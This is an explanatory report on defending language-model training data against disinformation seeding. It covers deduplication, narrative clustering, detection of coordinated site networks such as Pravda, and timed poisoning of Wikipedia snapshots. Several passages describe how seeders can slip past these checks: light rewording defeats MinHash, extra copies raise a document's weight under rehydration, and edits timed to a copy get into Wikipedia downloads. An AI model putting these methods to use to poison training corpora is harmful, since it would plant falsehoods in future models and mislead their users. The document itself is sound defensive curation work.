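If a second Pravda site reprints the false story about Zelenskyy's call with the Belgian prime minister character for character, the two pages are exact copies. If the site changes the headline and drops a paragraph, its page is a near-duplicate, which shares most of its wording with the first. A version retold in different words is a paraphrase, and a version in French is a translation. If the call had been real and two newspapers had each confirmed it with the prime minister's office, their articles would be independent reports of one event.

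| Relation between two pages | Shared wording | Usual way to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | All of it | A fingerprint of the whole text |
| Near-duplicates | Most of it | MinHash |
| Paraphrases | Little | Embeddings |
| Translations | Almost none | Embeddings that cover several languages |
| Independent reports | Little, apart from names and quotations | Embeddings, which group them with paraphrases |

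The last row is the main problem. Matching by meaning groups paraphrases with independent reports, but only the independent reports add evidence that the call took place.

### How MinHash pairs pages

MinHash treats each page as a set of short runs of words, such as FineWeb's five-word runs. The overlap between two pages is their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs found in both pages divided by the number found in either. If two pages have eight distinct runs between them and share three, their similarity is 3/8.

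Comparing the full sets for billions of pages would take too long, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on the method, explains the idea with a shuffled list of every distinct run in the corpus. A page's minhash is the first run in that list that the page contains.

The first run on the shuffled list that appears in either of two pages is equally likely to be any run in their combined set. The two minhashes agree when both pages contain that run and differ otherwise, so the chance that they agree equals the Jaccard similarity. Instead of shuffling a list, real software uses a hash function to turn each run into a random-looking number and takes the smallest number as the page's minhash. With 100 hash functions, each page gets a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two pages' signatures match estimates their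 similarity.

Ten billion pages still make 5 × 10^19 pairs of signatures. To avoid comparing them all, the software cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, like FineWeb's 14 groups of 8, and pairs two pages only if a whole band agrees. For pages with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r. All b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the software finds the pair with probability

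1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing flags two pages with 80% overlap as a candidate pair 99.96% of the time, and two pages with 30% overlap less than 5% of the time. FineWeb's stricter settings give about 92% and 0.1%. Many pipelines then compute the exact similarity of each candidate pair and discard pairs below a threshold, which is 0.80 in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) and 0.85 in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025).

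Light editing is enough to defeat this. Suppose an editor at a local paper changes every tenth word of a 300-word agency report to suit the house style. Each change breaks the five runs that contain the word, so about half of the runs survive. The two versions then share about 148 of 444 runs, a similarity of one third. FineWeb's settings would pair them about 0.2% of the time, and the looser 20 bands of 5 about 8% of the time, although any reader would call them the same article. A language model that retells a story in its own words changes far more than one word in ten.

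Engineering shortcuts can also let near-duplicates through. *Olmo 3* describes splitting the corpus into 32 parts and running MinHash on each part separately. If the split ignored content, twenty near-duplicates of one story would land in about 15 different parts, and one from each would survive. Exact copies would still be removed, because exact deduplication covered the whole corpus. The system in *FOLD* (2026) instead checks each new document against those already admitted. It found 94% to 97% of near-duplicates in tests on 30 million documents, a small fraction of a web corpus.

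### Matching by meaning

An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a small language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Curators usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Semantic deduplication uses embeddings to remove documents that repeat others in different words. The best-known method is SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. It groups broadly similar documents by their embeddings, compares every pair within each group, and keeps one document from each set of close matches. The grouping makes the method practical, since splitting a corpus into 10,000 equal groups cuts comparisons by a factor of 10,000. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports using 10,000 groups to deduplicate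 training videos, which removed about 30% of them.

*ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of a set of manufacturing pages taken from FineWeb. The developers embedded long documents in pieces and averaged the embeddings. Averaging is fine for finding redundant pages but could hide a planted paragraph in a long, otherwise ordinary article.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied semantic deduplication to English web text. MinHash first cut the collection from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and the semantic stage removed another 1.55 billion. Many of the semantic duplicates were pages built from a shared template, such as salary calculators for each American state, and some groups held hundreds of thousands of pages. A campaign that reuses one story template with different names should look similar, so the semantic stage would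 probably catch it.

The errors are much larger than MinHash's. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether pairs at each level of similarity were duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, more than a third were not duplicates. The errors are worst for specialised documents because they share so much terminology.

Li and colleagues reduced the damage with a voting rule. Each match gives a document between 2 and 8 points, depending on how close the match is. A document is removed only if its total passes 10, which takes at least two matches.

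| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches, judging each pair alone | Wrong matches, after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

If these post-voting rates of 22% to 44% hold for all 1.55 billion removed documents, between 340 and 690 million of them were not duplicates. Models trained with the semantic stage still did better on benchmarks than models trained without it. A developer who cares only about capability therefore has good reason to accept the loss, though the owners of the removed pages might object.

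A similarity threshold set for one embedding model also cannot be reused for another. Li and colleagues found that the same score corresponds to very different degrees of resemblance in different models, and that one model they tried was strongly biased toward the openings of texts.

The best evidence on translations concerns how they affect the models being trained, not how well tools detect them. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German. For models of different sizes, they computed the direction in which training on each text would change the model's weights. In small models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were increasingly similar.

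A large model may therefore learn from a story that Pravda publishes in dozens of languages much as it would from repeated copies. Pipelines don't generally look for translated copies, and the one in *FineWeb2* (2025) deduplicates each language separately. Kazdan and colleagues did not test whether any tool could find the translations. Similar changes to the weights also don't prove that a model comes to treat a claim as true.

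Researchers have found that documents in a corpus of synthetic text begin to crowd together at about a tenth of the size at which ordinary web text does. As more honest writers use language models, their pages may also become more alike, and semantic deduplication would then remove more of them by mistake.

### Clustering the news into stories

To find campaigns, a curator needs to go beyond deduplication and group passages that tell the same story, whatever their wording, into narrative clusters. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) describes a system that does this for 4,076 news sites. About half of the sites had good ratings for factual reporting, and the rest were split almost equally between mixed and poor ratings.

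Researchers collected 29 million articles published between January 2022 and July 2023. Because one article often covers several topics, they split the articles into passages of at most 100 words, which gave 428 million passages. They then embedded each passage with a model they had tuned on news and clustered the passages without setting the number of stories in advance. A passage joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise it can start a new one.

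Hanley and colleagues chose their similarity threshold using pairs of articles that people had graded on whether they covered the same story. A cosine similarity of about 0.50 gave the best F1 score, 0.793 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of the system's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds. Finally, they discarded every cluster in which one site supplied half or more of the passages, since many of these were page headers or author biographies. That left 146,212 clusters.

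Hanley and colleagues checked 30 clusters, reading up to 500 passages in each, and judged that 99.3% of the passages belonged. This figure doesn't show that each cluster holds a single story, because a passage only had to fit its cluster's summary, keywords and other passages, and a broad cluster has a broad summary. The largest cluster on reliable sites held 62,911 articles about Ron DeSantis, then governor of Florida. Other clusters covered companies' quarterly results, football matches and the symptoms of illness. By the study's definition, DeSantis announcing his run for president and Nikki Haley overtaking him in the polls are separate stories. Hanley and colleagues also print a sample pair of passages, with a similarity of 0.50, about two different Tesla crashes.

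So the passages in a cluster at this threshold often share a topic but not a specific claim. The invented Zelenskyy call might well be grouped with real reports of his diplomacy. A curator would need a second step to split the cluster by claim, perhaps with a language model that reads a few hundred passages at a time.

An article debunking the call would end up there too. Hanley and colleagues used another model to label each passage as for, against or neutral toward a noun such as "Ukraine". Those labels help to show a site's slant, but the curator needs to know whether a passage supports the claim itself, and a false report of the call and its correction could both be neutral toward Ukraine.

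### What web-scale clustering would cost

Clustering the 428 million passages took the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, not counting the embedding. Dolma 3 had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, 334 times the number of news articles. If its documents were as long as news articles, they would make 143 billion passages, and clustering them at the same rate would take about 4,000 chip-days. That is about five times the computing in one of Tice and colleagues' training runs, and a large developer could afford it.

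The same rate probably wouldn't hold, however, because the software has to find the nearest cluster for each passage, and a larger corpus has more clusters to search. If the number of clusters grew in proportion to the corpus and the software searched them all, the work would grow with the square of the corpus's size. It would then take 1.3 million chip-days, or about 3,700 years on one chip. Approximate search would reduce that a lot, so the actual compute needed is probably between the two figures.

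Clustering only the subjects that attract campaigns makes more sense. Dolma 3 already has a topic label for each document. If politics, health and similar subjects made up 5% of the corpus, clustering them would take between 200 and 3,400 chip-days by the same two calculations. Embedding the documents would take additional compute, but it is clearly feasible, since Li and colleagues' semantic stage handled almost eight billion documents.

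Other tools need much less computation. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SemHash, a semantic deduplication library, processed 1.8 million records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. How well it would match retold news is unclear.

### Hard cases

Many newspapers print the same news agency report, but they cut paragraphs, add their own and surround the text with different adverts. If one newspaper prints only the first half and adds nothing, the overlap is 50%, and FineWeb's settings would usually miss the pair. Deleting whole pages would be a mistake anyway, because a newspaper may have added original material, such as an interview with a local farmer. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes more generally that repeated text often covers only part of a document, so whole-document methods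 struggle to remove it without losing the rest. For wire reports, it is better to trim the repeated passage, as Dolma 3's last deduplication pass does for long verbatim passages, though not for reworded ones.

Public-health messages warrant more tolerance for repetition. Hanley and colleagues' cluster about fever, coughs and sore throats contained 42,581 articles from 1,241 reliable sites. Health agencies want everyone to repeat this advice, and a developer should want the model to know it well. If the curator kept only one passage from the cluster, the model would see the advice less often, and that passage might recommend a false cure.

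People repeat scripture deliberately. The 23rd Psalm in the King James Version is about 600 bytes, long enough for a filter like Dolma 3's to treat it as a repeated passage and remove it from sermons. That filter would miss modern translations, but embeddings would probably group them together. Many copies of the psalm are not evidence that its claims are true or that someone is running a campaign. A short list of exempt texts would solve this with little effort, if it covered more than one religion.

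Deduplication keeps a true story that only one outlet covers, such as a small paper's report of a poisoned well, because it resembles nothing else. But the rule that discards clusters dominated by one site would remove it. Hanley and colleagues lost nothing by discarding such stories, because they were studying how stories spread between sites. A curator who used the rule to choose training text would delete the small paper's report and keep a false story that 150 Pravda sites had published, because no single site supplied half of its cluster.

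The method is poorly suited to fiction about AI. Hundreds of stories in which a kind machine saves its owner may share a theme without sharing a claim, and most 100-word passages from them would describe rooms, journeys and conversations. A system tuned on news would probably scatter these passages over many clusters, and even if it grouped them, there would be no fact to check. The curator can reasonably leave such stories alone unless other evidence shows that one actor wrote them in bulk, in which case the curator can limit that actor's share of the training data.

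### What to do with a cluster

How a pipeline handles matching pages should depend on how closely they match. For exact copies and near-duplicates, keeping only one loses little, but pipelines choose which one by convenience. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that preferred documents from curated sources to those from Common Crawl, and recent documents to older ones. For news, it would be better to keep the earliest copy from a site with a good record, since a preference for recent text favors whoever copied last.

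*FineWeb2* keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates and records how many documents the cluster held. It uses that count to decide which documents to repeat in training, a method called rehydration. Rehydration improved results even for languages that gained little from deduplication. It makes sense if people tend to copy useful text, but if a document's weight rises with the number of copies, a seeder can raise that weight by publishing more copies.

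A narrative cluster may hold thousands of different articles, so capping the number kept makes more sense than keeping one copy. A cap of 1,000 documents per narrative would hold a campaign below the 2,000 or more documents that it usually took to plant a false fact in *Believe It or Not*, even if the campaign spread one claim over 10,000 sites. But the same cap would delete 98% of the DeSantis articles, so it can apply only to clusters that the curator has already narrowed to one claim and has some reason to suspect.

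The sample kept from a capped cluster needs its own limits per site or per operator. If 40,000 honest articles discuss a vaccine and a seeder adds 40,000 more, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 500 of the seeder's, so the cap will have reduced the honest text as much as the propaganda.

Human review is the best option for a suspicious cluster, because a person can check whether the claim is true and who first made it. But at ten minutes each, Hanley and colleagues' 146,212 clusters would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. Their useful way to shorten the list is to keep only the stories where unreliable sites published more articles than either reliable or mixed sites did. That leaves 6,762, or about seven months' work. This kind of comparison turned up a story alleging that some batches of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine were placebos, on which unreliable sites had published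 14 articles for every one on a reliable site. Like any method that relies on ratings, it works poorly for new sites.

### When repetition is evidence

A critic might object that any cap on narratives discards useful information. People reasonably trust a report more when many newspapers carry it, and a model trained on the whole web learns widely known facts partly because they appear on many pages. Cutting every widely repeated claim to the same level of repetition would make a well-documented earthquake look no more certain than a rumor.

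Each independent report of an event adds evidence that it happened. Suppose the odds that an event happened are 1 to 100 before you read any news, and a newspaper is five times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by five, so three of them bring the odds to 125 to 100, or a probability of about 56%. Twenty copies of one report multiply the odds by five only once, leaving the probability under 5%.

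Real cases fall between fully independent reporting and pure copying. A newspaper that phones a witness before printing an agency's story adds some evidence, and one that prints it unread adds none. The fair limit for a narrative would therefore rise with the number of independent sources behind it rather than with the number of pages.

The text of the articles alone can't show how many independent sources a story has. Wide coverage isn't suspicious in itself, since 62.5% of the stories in Hanley and colleagues' data appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites. Differences in wording used to be a fair sign that two writers had worked separately, because rewriting an article took effort. Language models can now do it with almost no effort, so different wording is much weaker evidence of independence. Shared mistakes are more informative. If forty differently worded articles all misspell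 a witness's name in the same way, they probably go back to one source. Hanley and colleagues also inferred which sites copy from one another using the order in which sites published each story, which doesn't depend on wording.

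## Telling a coordinated network from independent websites

To count independent sources rather than pages, a curator has to know which websites depend on one another. Publication order, shared mistakes, and the sites' servers, page code and registration records can all provide clues. Honest publishers leave the same clues, so two sites can be connected without deceiving anyone.

### Coordination and inauthenticity

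Publishers are coordinated when dependence between them makes their output one actor's work rather than independent testimony. A newspaper chain that runs the same editorial in sixty towns is coordinated, and so are papers that print the same news agency report. In both cases the coordination is open, because the chain's name appears on every paper and the agency's name appears above the report.

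Inauthenticity means hiding such a dependence from readers. The *Technical Report on FIMI Threats* (2024) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives the example of Boston Times, a site that carried English translations of articles from the Russian outlet Gazeta. A publisher can be inauthentic without belonging to a network, as when a drug company secretly pays for a single blog about migraines.

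Social media companies have often treated coordination and deception as the same thing. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues reviewed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) and found that most use Facebook's 2018 definition, which covers groups "working together to mislead others on who they are or what they are doing". That definition leaves out a lot of coordination. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancelled, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as a violation, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook users.

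Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate. They class Arab Spring protesters who hid their names from their governments as inauthentic but harmless. A curator needs a narrower test of authenticity, based on whether publishers hide their ties to one another or to a sponsor, not on whether they use their real names. Under this test, an anonymous blogger is authentic, but somebody who poses as twenty unconnected bloggers is not.

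### How VIGINUM connected 193 websites

VIGINUM's investigation for *Portal Kombat* (2024) began with the French-language Pravda site and linked it to four others, aimed at German, Polish, Spanish and English speakers. All five had the same page structure, sections and outgoing links, and used the same IP address (the numerical address of a server) in Russia. Four of the five were also registered on the same day, 24 June 2023.

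The design of the Pravda sites resembled that of some sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. Investigators found 41 of these town sites by searching for pages whose code contained the letters ZOV, a Russian pro-war symbol. The 41 sites had the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) as the Pravda sites, and their servers were in the same block of addresses. Investigators then used the Pravda sites' IP addresses to find 147 older portals named after Russian and Ukrainian towns, which brought the total to 193.

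According to registration records in the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the operator registered 25 of the sites on 2 December 2013, each less than three minutes after the last, and another 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. Archived copies of some sites had the logo of TigerWeb, the Crimean IT company, at the bottom of the page, but the live sites no longer showed it.

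The main weakness of this kind of evidence is that servers, page code and registration dates show who built or hosts a site, but not always who decides what it publishes. TigerWeb also builds ordinary websites for restaurants, sports clubs, clinics and transport firms, and in 2016 it apparently made one for the Crimean Football Federation. Treating every site with TigerWeb's technical traits as propaganda might therefore remove ordinary pages, such as restaurant menus, from the training data. VIGINUM suspects that TigerWeb works for an unidentified operator.

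The signals are also less independent than they look. A web developer who makes ten sites for ten unrelated customers may register them together, put them on one server and reuse one design, so three matching signals may amount to only one piece of evidence. VIGINUM's case is strong because the sites also all copied from the same kinds of source: pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and official local sites. The EEAS report likewise combines evidence of shared infrastructure with evidence of repeated copying.

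### How often innocent sites share the same signals

The table lists the main signals. The last column is a rough judgment, because investigations like VIGINUM's trace connections between websites but don't measure how often unrelated websites share the same kinds of connections.

| Signal | Where a curator can find it | Innocent sites that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Same server address | The crawler's connection to the site | Very many, since cheap hosting firms put many customers on one machine |
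| Same security certificate | Public certificate logs | Newspaper groups, and customers of some cheap hosts |
| Same analytics or advertising code | Raw page code | Few, mostly sister sites and clients of one agency |
| Registration minutes apart | Domain registration records | Few, mostly companies that buy names for several towns or brands |
| Same template | Raw page code | Very many for a popular theme, few for a home-made icon or odd string |
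| Links to one another | The link graph | Most chains, franchises and groups of charities |
| Matching publication times | Dates on pages, and crawl dates | Nearly all news sites on a big story, few on story after story |
| Copied stories | Deduplication records | Nearly all papers that buy agency reports |

Certificates can even be misleading. A certificate lets a browser check a site's identity, and one certificate can cover many domains. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* that real news sites often had more domains on their certificates than disinformation sites did, because parent companies use one certificate for all their papers.

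Shared advertising and analytics codes are better evidence. Google gives each advertising account its own code, which the site's owner pastes into the page, and the account can't be transferred to another person. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) reports that 10% of the sites it examined had an advertising code and 52% had an analytics code. The researchers could read 99% of the advertising codes and 77% of the analytics codes from the page's HTML, which Common Crawl keeps but text extraction discards. But a site can contain several people's codes, including those of a business partner or a contributing author, and sites without advertising or visitor statistics have no code to compare.

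A signal is stronger evidence of coordination the rarer it is among unrelated sites, and a curator can estimate its rarity by counting the sites in a crawl that share it. An icon shared by 200,000 sites probably came with some publishing software and doesn't indicate who owns them, but 46 sites sharing an icon are worth investigating.

### Judging each site by its infrastructure alone

Hounsel and colleagues trained a model to recognise individual disinformation sites, rather than links between sites, from their domain, certificate and hosting, ideally before they had published anything. They collected 551 disinformation sites, 553 real news sites and 555 other sites, and described each with 33 features. The most useful feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune", which separates news sites of any kind from the rest. Disinformation sites more often used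 two cheap domain sellers, while real news sites tended to have old registrations that would not expire for years. Server location hardly helped, because most sites in all three groups were American.

On this balanced collection, the model ranked a random disinformation site above a random site of another kind about 95% of the time. Hounsel and colleagues then ran it for five days on 1.3 million live websites. They checked 100 of the sites it labelled as disinformation by hand and found that about five actually were disinformation.

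Much of the drop comes from how rare disinformation sites are on the real web. The training data may also have contributed. Every real news site in it was still online, but only about a third of the disinformation sites were, so the model may have partly learned to recognise dead websites. Hounsel and colleagues considered the result good enough if a person discards the mistakes, and the pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. A filter that deleted sites automatically would have wrongly removed about 19 sites for each one it removed correctly.

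Later researchers have started from known falsehoods instead. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (2024) describes a method that starts with one article fact-checkers have judged false, finds the social media users who shared it, and ranks the websites behind the other links those users shared. The next round starts from the top-ranked sites. This should work for sites aimed at human readers, but it looks much less promising for Pravda. According to VIGINUM, Pravda's five western sites averaged about 31,000 visits in November 2023, and its social media posts drew almost no response.

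### Who copies whom

Publication times provide evidence that doesn't depend on servers or page code. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) presents NETINF, an algorithm that uses records of who published each story and when to infer the links along which stories travel.

NETINF treats each site as having picked up a story from exactly one earlier site. The chance that it came from a particular site falls as the delay grows, in proportion to

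e^(−Δ/α)

where Δ is the delay and α sets how quickly the chance fades. A story can travel along a real link with probability β, or arrive by some outside route with a much smaller probability ε. Checking every possible network would take far too long, so NETINF starts with no links and keeps adding whichever one most improves the explanation of the data. The improvements shrink as the network fills up, and this property guarantees a result close to the best possible.

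Suppose site A publishes 100 stories. Site B carries 60 of them one hour after A, and site C carries all 100 two hours after A. Because C follows B by only an hour, it could look as if C copies from B. Let α be one hour and β be 500 times ε. For each story it can explain, a new link into C then gains ln(500), or about 6.2 points, minus one point for every extra hour of delay compared with the site that published most recently before C.

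| Link | Stories it explains | Gain if added first | Gain once A → C is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | 100 | 561 | – |
| A → B | 60 | 373 | 373 |
| B → C | 60 | 373 | 60 |

NETINF adds the link from A to C first, then the one from A to B. Adding the link from B to C then improves the fit very little, so an analyst who stops adding links when the gains level off will correctly conclude that B and C both copy from A.

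NETINF recovered more than 90% of the links in artificial data, where the true network was known. Hanley and colleagues applied it to their narrative clusters, treating each cluster as one story. To look for coordination, they inferred the links from 40,325 stories spread mostly by unreliable and mixed-reliability sites. They then ran Louvain, a community-detection method that sorts sites into groups with many more internal links than chance would produce.

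The algorithms had no information about ownership, but one group they found contained 338 sites with names like South Indy News and North Alaska News, which presented themselves as local papers. Registration records showed that all of them had used the same domain seller, Epik. Hanley and colleagues identified their operator as Metric Media, which publishes algorithmically generated articles, and found that the sites largely repeated the same text.

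The clustering also found other groups that were just as tight but ordinary. The largest had 885 mainstream and tabloid sites, whose top stories were about the Kardashian family. The next had 492 local outlets, including television stations. Another had 334 international sites and grouped Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, with Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned broadcaster, because both covered company profits and similar news. Nothing in the clustering marked the 338 sites as different from the 492 local outlets. A person had to notice the names and look up the registrations, and even a shared domain seller doesn't prove common ownership, since sellers like Epik have many customers.

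The inferred links also don't always show copying. Hanley and colleagues recorded publication by date, and the average delay between a site and its supposed source was 38.4 days. Many of these pairs are probably two sites that covered the same broad topic a month apart. If a news agency is missing from the data, two papers that both print its reports will seem to copy each other. The study also covered only sites that had already been rated, so it tested whether the method could regroup known sites, not whether it could find new ones.

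Hanley and colleagues do not report whether the 338 sites identified Metric Media as their owner. That information would matter more to a curator than the sites' slight lean to the right, which the study also measured. The network is inauthentic if the sites leave out the owner's name, but if every site includes it, the network is a newspaper chain with poor articles.

### What carries over from social-media research

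Most research on coordination compares accounts. Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, studied 17.8 million X posts about the 2024 American election. They connected accounts that had shared similar sets of links, counting rare links more heavily than popular ones, and kept the 34 most central accounts in the resulting network. Of these, 15 had the same phrase in their profiles, including the same spelling mistake.

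When the researchers then looked at what these accounts promoted, they found six mock news outlets, four of them with identical content. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) extends the approach by linking accounts on different platforms that promote the same web domains. Both methods can lead a curator to a network of websites only if accounts promote it, and a seeder who writes for crawlers doesn't need such accounts.

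The mathematics transfers more easily. A curator can replace accounts with websites and shared links with shared stories. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, build on a formula for measuring how closely scientists collaborate:

w(u, v) = Σ 1/(n − 1)

The sum runs over everything that u and v both did, and n is the number of participants who did each thing. Suppose two honest newspapers both print 2,000 agency reports, each of which appears on 1,001 sites. Their tie is 2,000 × 1/1,000, or 2. If two fake outlets share 200 stories that only ten sites carry, their tie is 200 × 1/9, or about 22. Using the same popular agency therefore adds little to the tie between two papers.

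Iannucci and colleagues also give a shared action less weight the further apart in time the two accounts performed it, using the same kind of exponential curve as NETINF. They keep different types of action in separate layers, because a group that shares the same links could otherwise hide that pattern among thousands of random likes. Their method outperformed earlier ones on labelled campaigns. The equivalent for websites would be to keep text, links and infrastructure separate until the end, so that a curator can see which kind of evidence connects a group.

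Some assumptions used to detect coordination on social platforms don't hold for websites. A platform records the exact time of every post, and Mannocci and colleagues describe users' actions as typically visible and impossible to falsify. Website operators set their own publication dates, and a crawl shows only that a page existed on the day it was crawled. Copying between accounts is often suspicious, but copying between newspapers is usually paid syndication.

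Thresholds are a problem in both settings. Minici and colleagues kept accounts above the 99th percentile of centrality, a rule that always flags some accounts, even in a network of independent users. In their earlier tests, over 99% of the flagged accounts were real participants, but those tests used networks already known to contain an operation. Mannocci and colleagues note that the field still has no well-defined model of how similar independent users would look by chance. Curators could build one for news sites by measuring how much unrelated newspapers in the same country overlap in stories and timing. They could then flag only groups far above that level.

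### During the crawl or afterwards

Infrastructure signals exist from the day a site goes online, so a crawler could check them before fetching any articles. Given the results of Hounsel and colleagues' pilot, the crawler shouldn't use these signals to skip sites, but it should record them because they disappear. Of the 758 disinformation sites on Hounsel and colleagues' list, 575 were already offline or had changed hands, and the researchers could reconstruct the technical features of only 368 of those from archives and commercial records. TigerWeb's logo also survived only in old captures.

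A curator needs months of pages before comparing stories and times. NETINF in particular needs many stories to distinguish a regular pattern from a coincidence. After the comparison, the curator can apply the results to earlier crawls.

A curator who has confirmed one network should keep searching later crawls for its icon, page code and servers, because the network may add sites. New sites that reuse an old template are the easiest to catch. A few weeks after VIGINUM published its findings, *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from EDMO, a European body that brings fact-checkers together, reported that the network had expanded significantly.

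Human review is much more efficient for groups than for single sites, because one decision can cover 338 sites. A reviewer would look for the owner's name on the sites, compare it with the registration records, and read a sample of articles that appear on only one site in the group. The curator can then cap the group as a single operator, and remove it only if the reviewer finds that the sites hide their ties.

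### Four hard cases

A company that owns 200 local newspapers might run them all on one server, with one certificate, one advertising account and one template. The papers link to one another and print the same national news on the same morning. They would match nearly every signal in the table, and they are in fact coordinated, as readers know from the company's name on the site. The national pages should count once, which deduplication mostly handles already. Any cap should apply only to the text the papers share, not to the company as a whole, because each paper's report on its own town council is independent testimony that nobody else provides.

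Ten thousand blogs on one free publishing platform also share a server, certificate and template. These shared features aren't evidence of coordination, because the platform gives them to every customer. The blogs don't copy one another or post on a common timetable. Counting how many sites share each feature would prevent most false links between them, because a server address used by ten thousand unrelated blogs would then count for almost nothing. A seeder could still run thirty of these blogs, and only their text, links and timing could reveal the connection.

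A charity that works on malaria may have forty partner organisations in as many countries. Each has its own website, host and owner, so the infrastructure shows no connection. But they all link to one another, and on World Malaria Day they publish the same leaflet within an hour. NETINF would show forty sites repeatedly following the charity, much as Pravda's sites follow Russian news agencies. If each partner names the charity as its source, the connection is open, and the curator needs only to keep one copy of the leaflet per language. A partner that prints the charity's press releases as its own reporting hides a small dependence. Deleting a clinic's website over this would be harsh, so it is more sensible to trim the copied text.

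The volunteers are the hardest case. Suppose fifty people agree on a public forum to write about how AI systems ought to behave, and each posts essays on a personal blog with a note explaining the project. They use different hosts and different words, and they publish whenever they finish. Hardly any method in this section would find them, except perhaps through the forum page they all link to, and the curator knows about them because their notes disclose the project.

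Whether the volunteers count as one actor depends on how they work. If an organiser sends out drafts for the others to reword, the essays are one person's work, and a limit on the group is fair. If each volunteer argues from personal conviction, a common aim doesn't make them dependent, any more than it does for fifty economists who all favor free trade. A curator should also be careful about acting on the note itself, because if volunteers who explain their project get a lower weight than a similar group that keeps quiet, the next group has a reason to leave out the explanation. It would be better to treat the note as evidence of openness and limit the essays only if their text shows that they came from a common draft.

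## Protecting training text taken from Wikipedia

Volunteers with a shared cause can reach future models by editing Wikipedia, without needing blogs of their own. Almost anyone can edit the site, and it counts for more in training than its size suggests.

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but many developers sample it more heavily than ordinary web pages. According to figures in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected for OpenAI's GPT-3, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mix. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services for Wikipedia's non-profit host, the Wikimedia Foundation, suggests that model makers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data. Some developers also train quality classifiers using Wikipedia articles as examples of good text.

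Other websites copy Wikipedia's articles, so a false sentence can reach a corpus after editors have deleted it from Wikipedia. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, notes that models get Wikipedia text from official downloads or, perhaps more often, from larger collections such as Common Crawl. A curator who cleans the official download also needs to drop the crawled copies. Removing wikipedia.org pages from the crawl is easy, and near-duplicate matching should find many of the copies on other sites.

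### Edits timed for a copy

Editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But a corpus holds each article as it stood at one moment, so a bad edit that is live at that moment stays in the corpus for good.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker who made one attempt per article could get a bad edit into Wikimedia's copy of about 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of public edit history to measure how quickly editors undo changes. They also found that outsiders could predict fairly closely when Wikimedia would copy a given article.

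That estimate is conservative about timing, but it doesn't account for the limits and blocks that would stop one person from editing thousands of articles, so Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach it at scale. An attacker targeting only a few articles could do better by trying repeatedly. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions examined were easier to poison than the English one.

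Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit live for the whole copying period. If copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, random order protects

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles. This is probably a little high. By the paper's own figures, about 10% of reversions come more than a day after the edit, and those edits would be in the copy whatever the order. Another 22% come between an hour and a day later. If those edits last six hours on average, the protected share falls to about 84%. The remaining 16% can't be compared with the 6.5%, which is a deliberately low estimate, so these numbers don't show how much random order would help.

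The other defense is for Wikimedia to hold each copy for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. All these percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid, so they leave out false edits that nobody noticed.

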